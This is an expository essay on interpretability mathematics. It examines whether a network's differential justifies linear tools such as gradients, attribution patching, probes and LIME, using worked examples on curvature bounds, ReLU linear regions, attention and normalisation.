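# Does the differential justify treating neural networks as locally linear?

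## Differentials, networks and the argument to be tested

The differential of a function at a point is the linear map that best approximates how the function changes near that point. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, rely on it heavily. A neural network is a function made of many simple operations, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Nobody can work out the behaviour just by reading the weights. Linear maps are far easier to understand, so researchers often study the network's differential at one input instead of the network itself. The usual justification is that any differentiable function is approximately linear close enough to a given point. How much this justifies depends on how close the inputs must be, and calculus alone is not enough to determine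 that for a trained network.

### Linear maps and the differential

A vector is a list of numbers. A linear map L is a rule that turns vectors into vectors and has two properties. Adding two inputs adds their outputs, so L(u + v) = L(u) + L(v), and multiplying an input by any number a multiplies its output by a, so L(au) = aL(u). The line y = mx + c from school is linear in this sense only when c = 0. Mathematicians call a linear map with a constant added affine. Applying a linear map to a vector means multiplying the vector by a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers.

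School calculus approximates a curve near a point by its tangent. The differential does the same job for functions with many inputs and many outputs. A function f is differentiable at x if there is a linear map Df(x) such that

f(x + h) = f(x) + Df(x)h + o(|h|)

where h is a step away from x, |h| is the length of the step, and o(|h|) stands for an error that tends to zero even after division by |h|. That map is the differential. There can be only one. If two linear maps both met the condition, their difference A would satisfy |Ah|/|h| → 0 as h shrinks, but along any fixed direction this ratio does not change with the length of h, so it must have been zero all along. The term Df(x)h is the first-order estimate of the change in f, and the true change minus this estimate is the linearisation error.

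The Jacobian is the matrix that represents the differential in coordinates. Its entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j, which is the rate at which output i changes when only input j changes. If the function has one output, its Jacobian has one row. An inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles, normally the dot product) turns that row into a vector called the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Partial derivatives can exist at a point where the function has no differential, but if they exist and are continuous around the point, the function has a differential there.

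The function f(x, y) = x² + xy equals 3 at the point (1, 2). Its partial derivatives there are 2x + y = 4 and x = 1, so the Jacobian is the row [4 1] and the first-order estimate of the change for a step (h, k) is 4h + k. Multiplying out f(1 + h, 2 + k) gives a true change of 4h + k + h² + hk, so the linearisation error is h² + hk.

| Step | First-order estimate | True change | Linearisation error |
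|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A step ten times longer gives an error a hundred times larger. As a share of the true change, the error grows from about 4% to about 29%. The error also depends on the step's direction. The step (1, −1) is as long as (1, 1), but the estimate for it is exact.

The example also shows what "best" means in "best linear approximation". For the step (0.1, 0.1), another linear map, 4.2h + k, gives 0.52, which is exactly right, while the differential is off by 0.02. For the step (0.001, 0.001), the other map is off by about 0.0002 and the differential by only 0.000002. In any direction where the two maps disagree, the differential is more accurate once the step is short enough. The definition does not specify how short that is; working it out requires further facts about the function, such as a bound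 on its curvature.

Networks compose functions, so their differentials follow from the chain rule. If a function g acts on the output of f, the differential of the combined function is Dg(f(x))Df(x), the product of the two Jacobians. Suppose g squares its input. Its derivative at 3 is 6, so the Jacobian of the combined function at (1, 2) is 6 × [4 1] = [24 6]. The chain rule is exact for differentials, but it does not preserve the accuracy of the estimates. For the step (0.1, 0.1), the combined estimate is 3 and the true change is about 3.39, so squaring the output has raised the relative error from 4% to about 12%. In other combinations the errors partly cancel, so depth alone does not determine whether the relative error grows or shrinks.

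### Networks, activations and patching

A neural network is a composition of this kind, and the functions it composes are called layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without these nonlinear functions, the network would be a single affine map and would need no approximation.

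An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of the network holds while it processes an input. Everything the network computes from an activation is a function of that activation, so it has a differential too. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights, while interpretability methods hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to inputs or activations. Grosse explains in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of university course notes, that backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards, multiplies a vector by the transposed Jacobian using a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network once. The full Jacobian of a large network can have billions of entries, and there is rarely a reason to write it out.

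Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream equals the token's original embedding plus the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. They say that the stream has "a deeply linear structure". The phrase fits the addition, but each layer's output is a nonlinear function of the stream so far. Attention layers, which move information between positions, pass their scores through a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive proportions summing to one), and the remaining layers contain nonlinear units much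 like those of a plain network.

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input, reruns the rest of the network and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one, and looks at what has happened to the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Repeating this for other activations gives a map of where the model handles the landmark. Write c for the prompt under study, r for the other prompt, n(c) and n(r) for the activation of component n on each, and m for the metric, such as the difference between the two logits. The measured effect is then

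effect(n) = m(c, with n set to n(r)) − m(c)

This is the result of a real intervention and involves no approximation, but every component needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights.

Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a first-order estimate of what it would have shown:

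estimate(n) = (n(r) − n(c)) · (gradient of m with respect to n, at n(c))

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give this number for every component at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, who introduced the technique, is open about the assumption behind it, namely that the run is "a locally linear function of its activations", and reports that the estimate is decent for small activations and bad for large ones such as a whole residual stream. (Nanda patches from the clean prompt into the corrupted one and Kramár and colleagues do the reverse; the formula is the same with the roles exchanged.)

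The quadratic shows where such an estimate can go wrong. Let x and y be two activations, equal to (1, 2) on one prompt and (2, 3) on the other. Patching x alone changes the output by 5, against an estimate of 4. Patching y alone changes it by 1, as estimated. Patching both changes it by 7, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, because the term xy makes the two activations interact. The first-order estimate for patching both is always the sum of the separate estimates, here 5, so it cannot capture an interaction. A more basic problem is that the theorem describes what happens as the step h shrinks to zero, whereas in patching h is the difference between the activations on the two prompts, so the choice of prompts fixes its length.

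### Gradients as explanations

Researchers used derivatives to explain neural networks before deep learning, and *NeuralSens* (2020) cites work on networks' partial derivatives from 1994 and 1995. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) gave a general form to the idea that a gradient could explain an individual prediction. For a classifier with two classes, they defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient, at that input, of the predicted probability of the positive class. They tested this on a Gaussian process, not a neural network, that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. For nine of ten substructures already known to cause mutations, the gradients were mostly positive, as they should be. They also acknowledged that in the middle of a cluster of points, where the probability peaks, the gradient is zero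 even though some feature plainly decides the class. They proposed using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, in such cases, but conceded that it does not help where the probability is flat.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image networks. They began with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. This reasoning does not carry over directly to a deep network, whose class score is "a highly non-linear function" of the image. They therefore approximated the score near the given image by its first-order expansion and treated the derivative as the weight vector of a linear model. The absolute values of its entries, arranged as a picture, form a saliency map. They also offered a more modest reading, in which the map marks the pixels where the smallest change affects the score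 the most. This reading needs only the differential and does not assume that the network resembles a linear model at any distance from the image.

### Three linear objects

It is easy to confuse the differential with two other linear objects that researchers compute from networks.

The differential at a point depends only on the function and the point, not on a dataset or a choice of region.

A linear fit over a region depends on the region. A researcher samples points around an input, runs the network on them and picks the linear model with the smallest average error. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works roughly this way. For x² + xy, the least-squares fit to points spread evenly over the square between (1, 2) and (2, 3) has coefficients 5.5 and 1.5, while the differential at the corner (1, 2) has coefficients 4 and 1. Both are correct,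 but they describe the function at different scales. For a smooth function, the fit's coefficients approach those of the differential as the region shrinks to the point. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that no fit can be good on every neighbourhood unless the function belongs to the simple class of models being fitted. They conclude that searching for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighbourhood.

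A linear probe measures how well a linear boundary separates labels in one layer's activations; it does not approximate the network's outputs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take the activations h of one layer across a dataset and train a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) to predict a label from them, without changing the network. With language models, according to *LPASS* (2025), researchers typically place a probe after each layer and train it to predict a known property of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. The probe does not use the rest of the network, which turns the activation into an output. If someone labels points (x, y) by whether y exceeds 2, a probe on the pair will put all its weight on y, whether the function downstream is x² + xy or ignores y altogether. Alain and Bengio's own results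 illustrate this difference. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, random features were enough to cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning that would justify linear tools by way of the differential runs as follows.

1. The network is differentiable.
2. Its differential at a point is the best linear approximation to it near that point.
3. So its local behaviour is linear.
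4. So a linear tool shows what the network does.

Whether a network is differentiable depends on its architecture, and theorems can settle it. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) gives the standard reason for believing that networks are differentiable: training by gradient descent needs derivatives, so networks must have them, at least in the weaker sense that covers the ReLU. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and no linear map fits both sides. Grosse notes that software computes a derivative there anyway, and that the approximation will then be inaccurate but often does no harm. That seems fair for training but is less reassuring for explaining one particular activation, although landing exactly on a kink should be rare. A nearby kink is a more serious worry, because the differential then exists and is correct but may be useless a short distance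 away.

The differential is by definition the best linear approximation, in the limiting sense illustrated by the alternative map 4.2h + k, so no experiment on a network could count against this claim. Further theorems can give a distance within which the approximation is accurate, given a bound on the network's curvature or, for ReLU networks, the size of the region on which the network is exactly affine.

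The argument is weakest where it moves from the existence of a differential to the claim that the network's local behaviour is linear. "Local" first means "in the limit" and then "over the steps that matter to the researcher", and the definition of the differential doesn't justify that change. For example, x² + xy has a differential at (1, 2), but for the step (1, 1) the differential predicts a change of 5 when the true change is 7, an underestimate of 29%. Whether trained networks are closer to linear than this is an empirical question. Evidence comes from direct measurements of linearisation error and from comparisons of gradient estimates with the effects of real interventions. For example, activation patching measures the true change that attribution patching only estimates.

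Even if a network is close to linear around some input, a linear tool may not answer the question one has about it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that gradient scores explain a variation in the function's value, not the value itself. The gradient can be near zero where a classifier is highly confident, as in the flat regions that concerned Baehrens and colleagues. The explanation is then mathematically correct but almost empty, and it does not help someone who asks why the classifier gave that answer. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues further that a single local explanation carries no information about a complex decision function unless one also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby.

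The clearest evidence on this last inference comes from networks that researchers build so that the right explanation is known in advance, and from interventions. Linear readouts of language models are less direct evidence, because an average of Jacobians over many inputs, or a probe trained on labels, is not the differential at the point in question. The theorem therefore does not explain why such a tool works, and a tool's failure is not evidence against the theorem.

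## What the theorem guarantees, and at what distance

A function has at most one differential at a point, but its uniqueness doesn't determine which linear map is most accurate for a step of fixed length.

### One differential, many rivals

The differential is unique because any two linear maps that meet the definition must agree along every direction. If a rival linear map M differs from the differential L along a direction v of length 1, their estimates at distance t differ by t|(L − M)v|. The error of the differential shrinks faster than t, so once t is small enough, the error is less than half that gap and the differential is more accurate than M. The smaller the difference between the maps along v, the shorter the step has to be. For x² + xy at (1, 2) and steps (h, h), the differential is more accurate than the earlier rival 4.2h + k below h = 0.05 and less accurate above it. Compared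 with 4.02h + k, it is more accurate only below h = 0.005.

However short a step is, if the differential's error for it is not zero, some other linear map gives the exact change. For the step (1, 1), the true change is 7 and the differential gives 5, but the linear map 5h + 2k gives 7. Least-squares fits over a region make use of this freedom to choose a different map.

### The remainder bound and the validity radius

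To get a distance out of the limit, one needs to know how fast the differential itself changes. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use the term curvature constant for the smallest K with

‖Df(y) − Df(x)‖ ≤ K|y − x|

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix A stretches a vector. If f has second derivatives, K is a ceiling on their size. The condition can cover all pairs of points or, in what they call the anchored version, only pairs that include the point of interest, which often allows a smaller K.

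The bound on the error takes two lines. The change in f along a step is the sum of the slopes met on the way, so the linearisation error is

f(x + h) − f(x) − Df(x)h = ∫₀¹ [Df(x + th) − Df(x)]h dt

The bracket has size at most Kt|h|, so the integrand has size at most Kt|h|². The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so the error is at most (K/2)|h|².

The radius within which the linear approximation is valid depends on the error tolerated. A step no longer than √(2ε/K) keeps the error within a fixed amount ε. A step in direction v no longer than 2p|Df(x)v|/K keeps it within a fraction p of the first-order estimate. The radius for relative error therefore shrinks when the slope is small or the curvature is strong. Both formulas give lower bounds on the true radius because they assume the worst-case curvature throughout the step.

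The quadratic x² + xy has K = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. For a tolerance of 0.02, the formula gives a radius of 0.129 in every direction. The true radius is 0.141 along the diagonal and unlimited along (1, −1), where the estimate is exact.

For a network the difficulty is K. It has to hold along the whole step, so derivatives at x alone cannot supply it, and in a deep network the available ceilings grow quickly. Entesari and colleagues prove a rule for composition. Let Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant of f, be the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. If g runs first and f second, then in the ordinary Euclidean norm

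K(f∘g) ≤ K(g)·Lip(f) + K(f)·Lip(g)²

For ten identical layers with curvature c and Lipschitz constant 1, applying the rule repeatedly bounds the network's curvature by 10c. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, the bound is about 524,000c. The actual curvature may be far lower, but we can't assume that without measuring it.

Given a value for K, Entesari and colleagues use the bound to certify that no small perturbation changes a classifier's answer. If the correct class leads by a margin m, and the lead has a gradient of length g, the lead cannot vanish before the distance r at which gr + Kr²/2 = m. With m = 1 and g = 2, the differential alone suggests r = 0.5. A curvature bound of K = 1 reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.45, and K = 10 reduces it to 0.29.

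Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, avoid a ceiling for the whole network because of this growth with depth. They look only at the segment between an activation and its patched value. If δ is the step and H the Hessian at the starting activation, the error of attribution patching is

½δᵀHδ + remainder, with |remainder| ≤ (L₃/6)|δ|³

where L₃ limits how fast the Hessian changes along that one segment. This is a more informative formula than the quadratic bound, since it gives the sign of the leading error as well as its size. It still needs a constant that describes the whole path.

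### Saturation and overshoot in one function

Suppose a metric depends on a single activation a through m(a) = sigmoid(4a) = 1/(1 + e^(−4a)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is 4m(1 − m). One experiment patches the activation from 2 to 0, and another from 0 to 2.

| | From a = 2 to a = 0 | From a = 0 to a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 0.0013 | 1 |
| First-order estimate | −0.0027 | 2 |
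| Estimate with the second derivative added | −0.013 | 2 |
| True change | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Longest step with error below 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Longest step with error below 10% of the estimate | 0.047 | 0.29 |

At a = 2 the metric is already 0.9997, close to its maximum of 1, so the curve is nearly flat, which is called saturation. The derivative there is correct, but the estimate it gives is too small by a factor of about 186. A researcher who ranked components by this estimate would put this one near the bottom, although setting its activation to zero halves the metric. Starting from a = 0, where the curve is steepest, the derivative is also correct, but the estimate is four times too large. It predicts a change of 2 in a metric that cannot leave the interval between 0 and 1.

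Using the second derivative at the starting point does not correct either estimate. At a = 0 it is zero, because the curve changes there from bending upwards to bending downwards. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, |δᵀHδ|/(2|estimate|), which compares the leading error term with the estimate. From a = 2 the score is 4, a clear warning. From a = 0 it is 0, the same as for a linear function. Their theory allows for such cases by bounding the cubic remainder, but here the bound is 10.7 and the actual error is 1.5, so the bound is too loose to be useful. How well Hessian corrections work on language models has to be tested in experiments with real interventions.

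The last two rows of the table show that the distance over which the approximation is good depends on the chosen tolerance. With an absolute tolerance, the saturated point has the larger radius, because the function changes very little near it. With a relative tolerance, its radius is about six times shorter, because the true change soon exceeds the tiny estimate. For ranking components by importance, relative error is usually the bigger concern.

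### ReLU networks are exact up to an edge

A ReLU network, by contrast, has exactly zero linearisation error inside a region around its input x. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, define this region using the activation pattern, the list of which units are on and which are off. While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs zero, so the number z entering each unit and the network's final output are affine functions of the network's input. A unit keeps its state as long as z stays on the same side of zero, which restricts the network's input to one side of a hyperplane. The inputs that satisfy this condition for every unit form a convex polyhedron, called the linear region around x.

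The distance to the edge follows from the same fact. Within the region, z(x + h) = z(x) + ∇z·h, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the network's input. The unit switches when this sum reaches zero. The shortest step that gets there runs straight along ∇z or against it and has length |z|/|∇z|, so

distance to the edge = minimum over all units of |z|/|∇z|

A unit whose gradient is zero can be ignored, because its z is constant throughout the region. For other measures of length, the dual norm of ∇z replaces |∇z|. For instance, if a step's length is its largest entry in absolute value, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇z.

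Here is a small network with inputs x and y:

z₁ = 3x + 4y − 8

z₂ = x − y

z₃ = ReLU(z₁) − 2ReLU(z₂) − 0.5

output = ReLU(z₃)

At the point (3, 1) all three units are on.

| Unit | z | Gradient | Distance to its edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 5 | (3, 4) | 1 |
| z₂ | 2 | (1, −1) | 1.41 |
| z₃ | 0.5 | (1, 6) | 0.08 |

The nearest edge belongs to z₃, at a distance of 0.08. The step (0, 1) is twelve times as long, but the estimate of 6 is exact because the step leads away from the edge and stays inside the region. The step (0, −1) crosses the edge a twelfth of the way along, so the estimate is −6 when the true change is −0.5.

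Because the region is convex, Lee and colleagues can check a step by comparing which units are on at its two ends. If the same units are on at both, the whole segment lies in one region and the estimate is exact, however long the step. If the patterns differ, the estimate may still be right, since two neighbouring regions can share the same linear coefficients. The minimum formula is therefore a lower limit on the distance over which the differential stays the same.

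The curvature bound doesn't help with these networks, because the differential jumps at an edge and no finite K can cover a jump. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) notes that the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere. The Hessian at (3, 1) is therefore zero, which could wrongly suggest that the estimate holds at any distance. All the nonlinearity is at the edges. Once a step has crossed one edge, the error is the change in slope times the distance travelled beyond it, which in the example is 6 × 11/12 = 5.5. How far away the edges are in practice is an empirical question, though *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes the regions of normally trained networks as small.

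At a point on an edge, where some z is zero, the distance is zero and there is generally no differential. For a single ReLU at 0, a linear map with slope a has error |1 − a||h| on one side and |a||h| on the other. Whatever a is, one of these is at least |h|/2, so the error never shrinks faster than the step. Software usually treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, which can give the wrong derivative even where the function is smooth. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope at 0 is 1, but the chain rule with that convention gives 0.

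### What sets the curvature in transformers

Most current language models use functions similar to the ReLU, such as GeLU and SiLU. Zhang and Wang point out that these functions and the softmax are smooth, and that normalisation layers are smooth except at inputs with zero variance. So the differential exists practically everywhere in such a model. The open question is how large K is, and both attention and normalisation contribute to K.

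In an attention head the softmax turns scores into proportions p₁, p₂ and so on. Raising the score of token j increases pⱼ at the rate pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and lowers every other pᵢ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the Jacobian made up of these rates stretches a vector by at most

p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎)

where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two largest proportions. The ceiling reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share all the attention equally. It falls to zero as one token takes everything, and it is also small when attention spreads thinly: for 100 equal tokens it is 0.01. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) establishes the limit of 1/2 for a whole family of ways to measure length (all the p-norms), where earlier work had often assumed 1.

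With only two tokens, the proportion p of attention on one of them is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so the metric sigmoid(4a) also models an attention head whose score difference is 4a. The metric's second derivative contains the factor 1 − 2p, which *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) derives as the simplest case of the second derivative of attention. A head with p = 0.9997 is saturated. A patch that moves its attention to the other token can change its output by the full difference between the two tokens' contributions, but the gradient barely reflects this.

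Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, analyze the extreme case in which the token vectors grow so long that each position typically attends to a single token. As the vectors grow, the terms of the Jacobian that describe changes in attention vanish exponentially fast, leaving the differential of a head that copies from a fixed position. They add that this limit oversimplifies, because real attention usually falls on more than one token. Still, the closer a head comes to this limit, the less its differential reflects changes in where the head copies from.

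The attention scores add their own nonlinearity, because each is the dot product of a query and a key that both depend on the input. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. They consider a position whose token is zero. All its scores are then zero, so it attends equally to every token. The derivative of its output with respect to its own token then includes the variance of all the tokens, which has no upper bound.

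An example with one-dimensional tokens shows how far off the first-order estimate can be. Let the tokens be 0, 10 and −10, let the scores be products of tokens, and let the output be the weighted mean. At the first position the slope is 1/3 + 200/3 = 67, so the estimated change for a step from 0 to 1 is 67. But a weighted mean cannot exceed the largest token, and the true change is about 10.

A linear map can have a Lipschitz constant of 67 and no linearisation error, so the Lipschitz constant does not measure curvature. The two are connected in attention because the output must stay within the range of the tokens, so a slope of 67 cannot last beyond a step of about 0.15. The composition rule also connects them, because it multiplies the Lipschitz constant of one layer by the curvature of another.

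Normalisation keeps these quantities finite. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, and learned scales follow. As Castin and colleagues explain, the vectors that enter attention then lie on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on the learned parameters. For n tokens of length at most R they prove that the Lipschitz constant of a head is at most

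√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^(1/2)

where V is the head's value matrix and A combines its query and key matrices. This grows like R² and like the square root of the number of tokens. On text from *Alice in Wonderland* run through BERT, an early language model, they found slower growth, roughly like the fourth root. The short statement in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, is that attention is locally but not globally Lipschitz. Over a bounded set of inputs its second derivatives have a ceiling too, so a finite K exists for each head, though nothing in these theorems makes it small.

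Dividing a vector by its length is also nonlinear. If x moves sideways by a distance t, the differential gives t/|x| as the sideways movement of the normalised vector. The true sideways movement is that estimate multiplied by 1/√(1 + (t/|x|)²). The estimate is 0.5% too large for a step a tenth as long as x, and 41% too large for a step as long as x. This fits Nanda's report that attribution patching does badly on whole residual streams, although other nonlinearities could also explain that. The worst case for LayerNorm is a vector whose entries hardly vary. Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a formula for LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant that is proportional to 1/√ε.

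### Which conclusions of linear algebra carry over

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, any conclusion about the affine map also holds for the network, but for smooth networks each such conclusion holds only under a condition.

Invertibility matters for recovering an activation from what the network computes from it. The inverse function theorem guarantees that a map is invertible near x if it has as many outputs as inputs, its differential varies continuously, and its Jacobian at x is invertible. The map is one-to-one within a distance s/K of x, where s is the smallest factor by which the Jacobian at x stretches any vector and K bounds how fast the Jacobian changes. Within that distance, the linear part keeps two outputs at least s times as far apart as their inputs, and the nonlinear part can offset only some of that separation. Farther away, different inputs may have the same output.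 This can happen even if the Jacobian is invertible at every point, as it is for the map (x, y) → (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y), which sends (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to the same place. Guaranteeing invertibility everywhere therefore requires a stronger, global condition. For a residual layer x + f(x), Kim and colleagues use Lip(f) < 1, which standard attention cannot meet on unbounded inputs.

The rank of the Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which the output can move to first order. If the rank is low and constant throughout a neighbourhood of an activation, the output depends on only a few directions near that activation. A low rank at the activation alone does not guarantee this. For example, the map (x, y) → (x, y²) has rank 1 at the origin and rank 2 wherever y is not zero. When the differential is continuous, a short enough step can raise the rank but cannot lower it, so a high rank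 at one point is safer evidence about the rank nearby than a low one.

Additivity is the property that circuit analysis leans on most, since it lets researchers add up the separate effects of components. For steps h and k in two components, the joint effect minus the two separate effects is

hᵀH₁₂k + terms of third order and higher

where H₁₂ is the off-diagonal block of the Hessian, which holds the mixed second derivatives between the components. In x² + xy, patching from (1, 2) to (2, 3) gave separate effects of 5 and 1 and a joint effect of 7. The missing 1 is this term. Additivity is not the same as linearity: x² + y² is curved in both variables, but its effects add up exactly because it has no mixed derivative. Zhang and Wang note that measuring the off-diagonal terms takes a number of Hessian computations that grows with the square of the number of components. For the 144 attention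 heads of GPT-2 small there are 10,296 pairs.

Attention produces such terms because a head's output is a product of attention weights and value vectors. Patching a query changes the weights, and patching a value changes what they multiply. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* analyzes the combinations. Between queries and keys, part of the mixed derivative comes from the curvature of the softmax and part from the product that forms the score, and the second part can be nonzero where the first is zero. Suppose a head's output is sigmoid(s)·v, starting at s = 0 and v = 1. Patching s to 2 adds 0.38, patching v to 3 adds 1, and patching both adds 2.14, so more than a third of the joint effect comes from the interaction between the patches.

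In ReLU networks, components can interact even where the Hessian is zero. For example, ReLU(x + y − 1) has zero gradient and zero Hessian at (0, 0). Setting only x or only y to 1 leaves the output at 0, but setting both to 1 raises it to 1. This unit computes a logical AND, which can't be detected from any derivative at (0, 0).

The same unit shows that a zero differential at one point does not make a function constant, since the unit is constant only up to the edge at a distance of 0.71. A smooth function with a zero differential at a point may not be constant over any distance around it. Grosse gives the example −w⁴, whose first and second derivatives are both zero at w = 0, although the function falls by 0.0001 at w = 0.1 and by 16 at w = 2. Even knowing every derivative at a point is not enough. The function e^(−1/w²), set to 0 at w = 0, has every derivative equal to zero there but is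 positive everywhere else. To show that a function is constant on a region, one has to know that its differential is zero throughout the region. A component can therefore matter a great deal even if the gradient is zero at one activation, as in the middle of the clusters that Baehrens and colleagues described.

### Directions need an inner product

For a function with one output, the differential at a point is called a covector. It takes a step and returns a number, and its coordinates are the single row of the Jacobian. Grosse remarks that the gradient ought to be a row vector too, though machine learning usually treats it as a column. The distinction matters when the coordinates change.

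Suppose a metric depends on two activations as f(x, y) = 2x + y. Its gradient is (2, 1), which points mostly along x. If we multiply the weights leading into the first activation by ten and divide the weights leading out of it by ten, the network still computes the same function. This works for ReLU units too, since ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). The first activation is now u = 10x, so the metric is 0.2u + y and its gradient is (0.2, 1), which points mostly along y. The rescaling has moved the "most important direction" from one activation to the other without changing the network's behaviour.

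Rescaling the coordinates does not change the first-order estimate. The step (1, 1) in the old coordinates is (10, 1) in the new ones, and the estimate is 3 in both. Attribution patching applies a covector to a given step, so it gives the same answer whatever the scaling. But any method that measures importance by the gradient's direction, its length or the size of its entries depends on the units. This matters less for pixels, which all share one unit, than for hidden activations.

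The rescaling in the example changed the meaning of length. The direction of steepest increase is the direction of the unit-length step with the largest estimate, so it depends on the inner product, which determines which steps have unit length. The singular vectors of a Jacobian depend on two measures of length, one for inputs and one for outputs. The leading singular vector on the input side is the unit-length step that produces the longest change in the output. If the Jacobian is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the leading direction is x. After the rescaling the entries are 0.2 and 1, and the leading direction is y. The rescaling also changes the distance to an edge, the constant K and the validity radius, which are all stated in units of length, but it does not change the rank or the set of steps that the Jacobian sends to zero.

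Some parts of a transformer have no natural inner product. Multiplying one coordinate of every query in a head by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every key by ten leaves all the attention scores unchanged, so no scaling of query space is more correct than another. The residual stream is a partial exception. RMSNorm divides by the ordinary length of the raw vector, so stretching a single coordinate generally changes what the network computes. This is a reason to prefer the usual dot product there, but not a decisive one, because two steps of equal length still need not be equally likely to occur. A researcher could just as reasonably measure a step relative to how much the activation varies across a dataset, and would then often find a different leading direction.

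## Linear fits over a region, a path or a whole dataset

At x = 0 the function f(x) = x³ has slope 0, so its differential there predicts no change for any step. Yet a flat line is a poor description of the function between −1 and 1. For x uniform on that interval, the line bx with the smallest mean squared error has slope

b = (mean of x⁴)/(mean of x²) = (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6

The average of the derivative 3x² over the same interval is 1. A slope of 0.75 minimizes the largest error. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the least-squares slope and the average derivative are both 3.

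| Criterion | Values of x | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Differential at 0 | Steps from 0 that shrink to nothing | 0 |
| Smallest mean squared error | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.6 |
| Smallest maximum error | All of [−1, 1] | 0.75 |
| Average derivative | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1 |
| Smallest mean squared error | Standard normal | 3 |
| Average derivative | Standard normal | 3 |

Over the interval, the line 0.6x has a mean squared error of 0.023, against 0.143 for the flat line. But within 0.55 of zero, the flat line is closer to x³ than 0.6x is. On an interval from −c to c, the least-squares slope is 0.6c² and the average derivative is c², so both approach the differential's slope of zero as c shrinks. Three widely used explanation methods, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, each use a different set of inputs that extends well beyond the immediate neighborhood of a point.

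### LIME fits outputs on altered inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work with any model, using only its outputs. They describe an input by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image (patches of similar colour). A vector z′ of ones and zeros records which parts are present. LIME deletes parts at random, runs the model f on each altered input z and looks for the weights w that minimise

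Σ π(z)(f(z) − w·z′)², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the original input x and the altered one, and σ sets how quickly a sample's influence falls with distance. A cap on the number of nonzero weights keeps the explanation short enough to read.

For images the neighbourhood is large, even though the factor π suggests a small one. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default procedure, in which each superpixel has a 50% chance of being replaced by its mean colour. The photographs in the paper's experiments averaged about 60 superpixels, so nearly every sample has between 18 and 42 of them replaced. By the paper's formula, an image with half its superpixels replaced still gets a weight of 0.50, compared with 1 for the intact image.

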